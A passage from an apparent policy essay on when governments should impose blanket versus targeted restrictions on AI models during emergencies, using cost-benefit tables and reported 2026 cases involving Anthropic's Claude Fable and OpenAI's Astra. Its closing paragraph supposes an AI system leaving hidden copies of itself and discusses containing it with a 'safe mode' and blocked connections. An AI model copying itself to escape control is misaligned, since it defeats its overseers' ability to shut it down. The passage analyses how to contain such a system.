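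A loss of credibility could easily outweigh the benefit of a short ban. Suppose a false alarm delays the response to the next real emergency by a day, and that emergency does 100 units of harm a day. A blanket measure would have prevented 76 units that day (it blocks 95 per cent of the harm, but a fifth of that moves elsewhere). A one-in-six chance of such a delay would cancel the 12.5 units that the four-day ban gained.

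Mowshowitz thinks the June order could have the opposite effect. He considers it a bad mistake, but sees a possibly large "silver lining" because it proved that the government will act despite great economic and political damage. He may be right that companies that remember June will probably comply faster with the next order. But companies that think officials overreacted may doubt the next order even as they obey it, and may volunteer less information. Officials who were embarrassed once may also hesitate to issue another order.

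A tornado warning protects people only if they choose to take shelter, but an AI order can work even when customers doubt the danger, because the provider can switch off the model for them. The false-alarm objection is therefore strongest where officials need voluntary help, for example when they ask hospitals to install fixes overnight or companies to reveal flaws.

### Starting broad and then narrowing

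Both sides of this argument can accept a short blanket restriction that officials narrow as evidence arrives. Only s changed in the first example, but in the next one n also rises as investigators learn which accounts are responsible. H, b and K stay at 100, 0.95 and 15, and the new values of n are again invented.

| Day | n | s | Extra benefit of the blanket measure | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
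| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 41.25 | 26.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 24.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 13 | −2 |

Officials should switch to the targeted measure on the fourth day. By then the blanket measure has gained about 81 units, over six times as much as in the first example, because targeting was so poor at the start. Most of the gain comes on the first day. A blanket measure that takes officials three days to approve would miss nearly all of it.

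OpenAI's August restrictions show that narrowing a restriction can take much longer than this. TechSpot reports that some of the paused jobs soon resumed, but many involving Astra did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI had determined 11 days earlier that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A company can tolerate such a delay in its own experiments, but customers who depend on a model would find it much harder.

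The combined approach works only if several conditions hold. One is that harm is already under way, or is likely soon and hard to undo. For a flaw that nobody is exploiting and that could do only limited damage, it is better to follow the security executives' June letter, which asked for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026). The company could then repair the flaw while the model stays online.

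The broad measure also has to act on the source of the danger and be easy to reverse. Withdrawing a hosted model meets both tests if customers are misusing it. If the attackers have a downloaded copy, withdrawing the hosted one would barely hinder them, so b is close to zero and the restriction would still cause full disruption, with almost no benefit.

Investigators still need evidence after a model goes offline, but once nobody can use it, they cannot watch for new misuse and have to rely on old records. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Anthropic says it requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. When officials order a withdrawal, they should tell the provider to preserve such records, or the evidence may start to disappear before the investigation ends.

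They also have to tell the provider what they suspect. The June letter left this out, so Anthropic's engineers had to work out what the government wanted fixed. Krikorian adds that the administration told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while the company carried out the order. If the testers' findings stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether a narrower restriction would now be enough.

To narrow a blanket restriction, officials need to set a requirement that engineers can meet. In June, Mowshowitz thought that a fix for the method Amazon had found was probably easy, but that a fix for all such methods was probably impossible. Officials should ask for the narrow fix, and they should not change the test the provider has to pass unless new evidence shows that it was too weak.

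Vetted defenders should get the model back first, or keep it throughout. Suppose 10 of the 15 units of K in the first example come from lost defence. Exempting defenders would cut K to 5, and a ban on everyone else would be worthwhile for 12 days instead of four. The exemption would let through a little more harm if attackers hijacked a defender's account, but b would have to fall a lot to cancel the benefit.

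The decision to continue also needs an outside check. Krikorian wants companies to have a way to contest such orders, with independent review of whether the government's judgment was right. There may be no time for either on the first day, but there should be by the third or fourth, when the example suggests the ban may already be doing more harm than good.

Officials have to narrow a blanket restriction more slowly if an AI system may have left hidden copies of itself. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode", in which they run with limited functions while engineers check them. A data centre could, for example, run hospital records on isolated machines while keeping its AI chips off. Harmless users would recover some of what they had lost. Until officials had evidence that the system was gone, they could keep blocking the connections it would need to spread.
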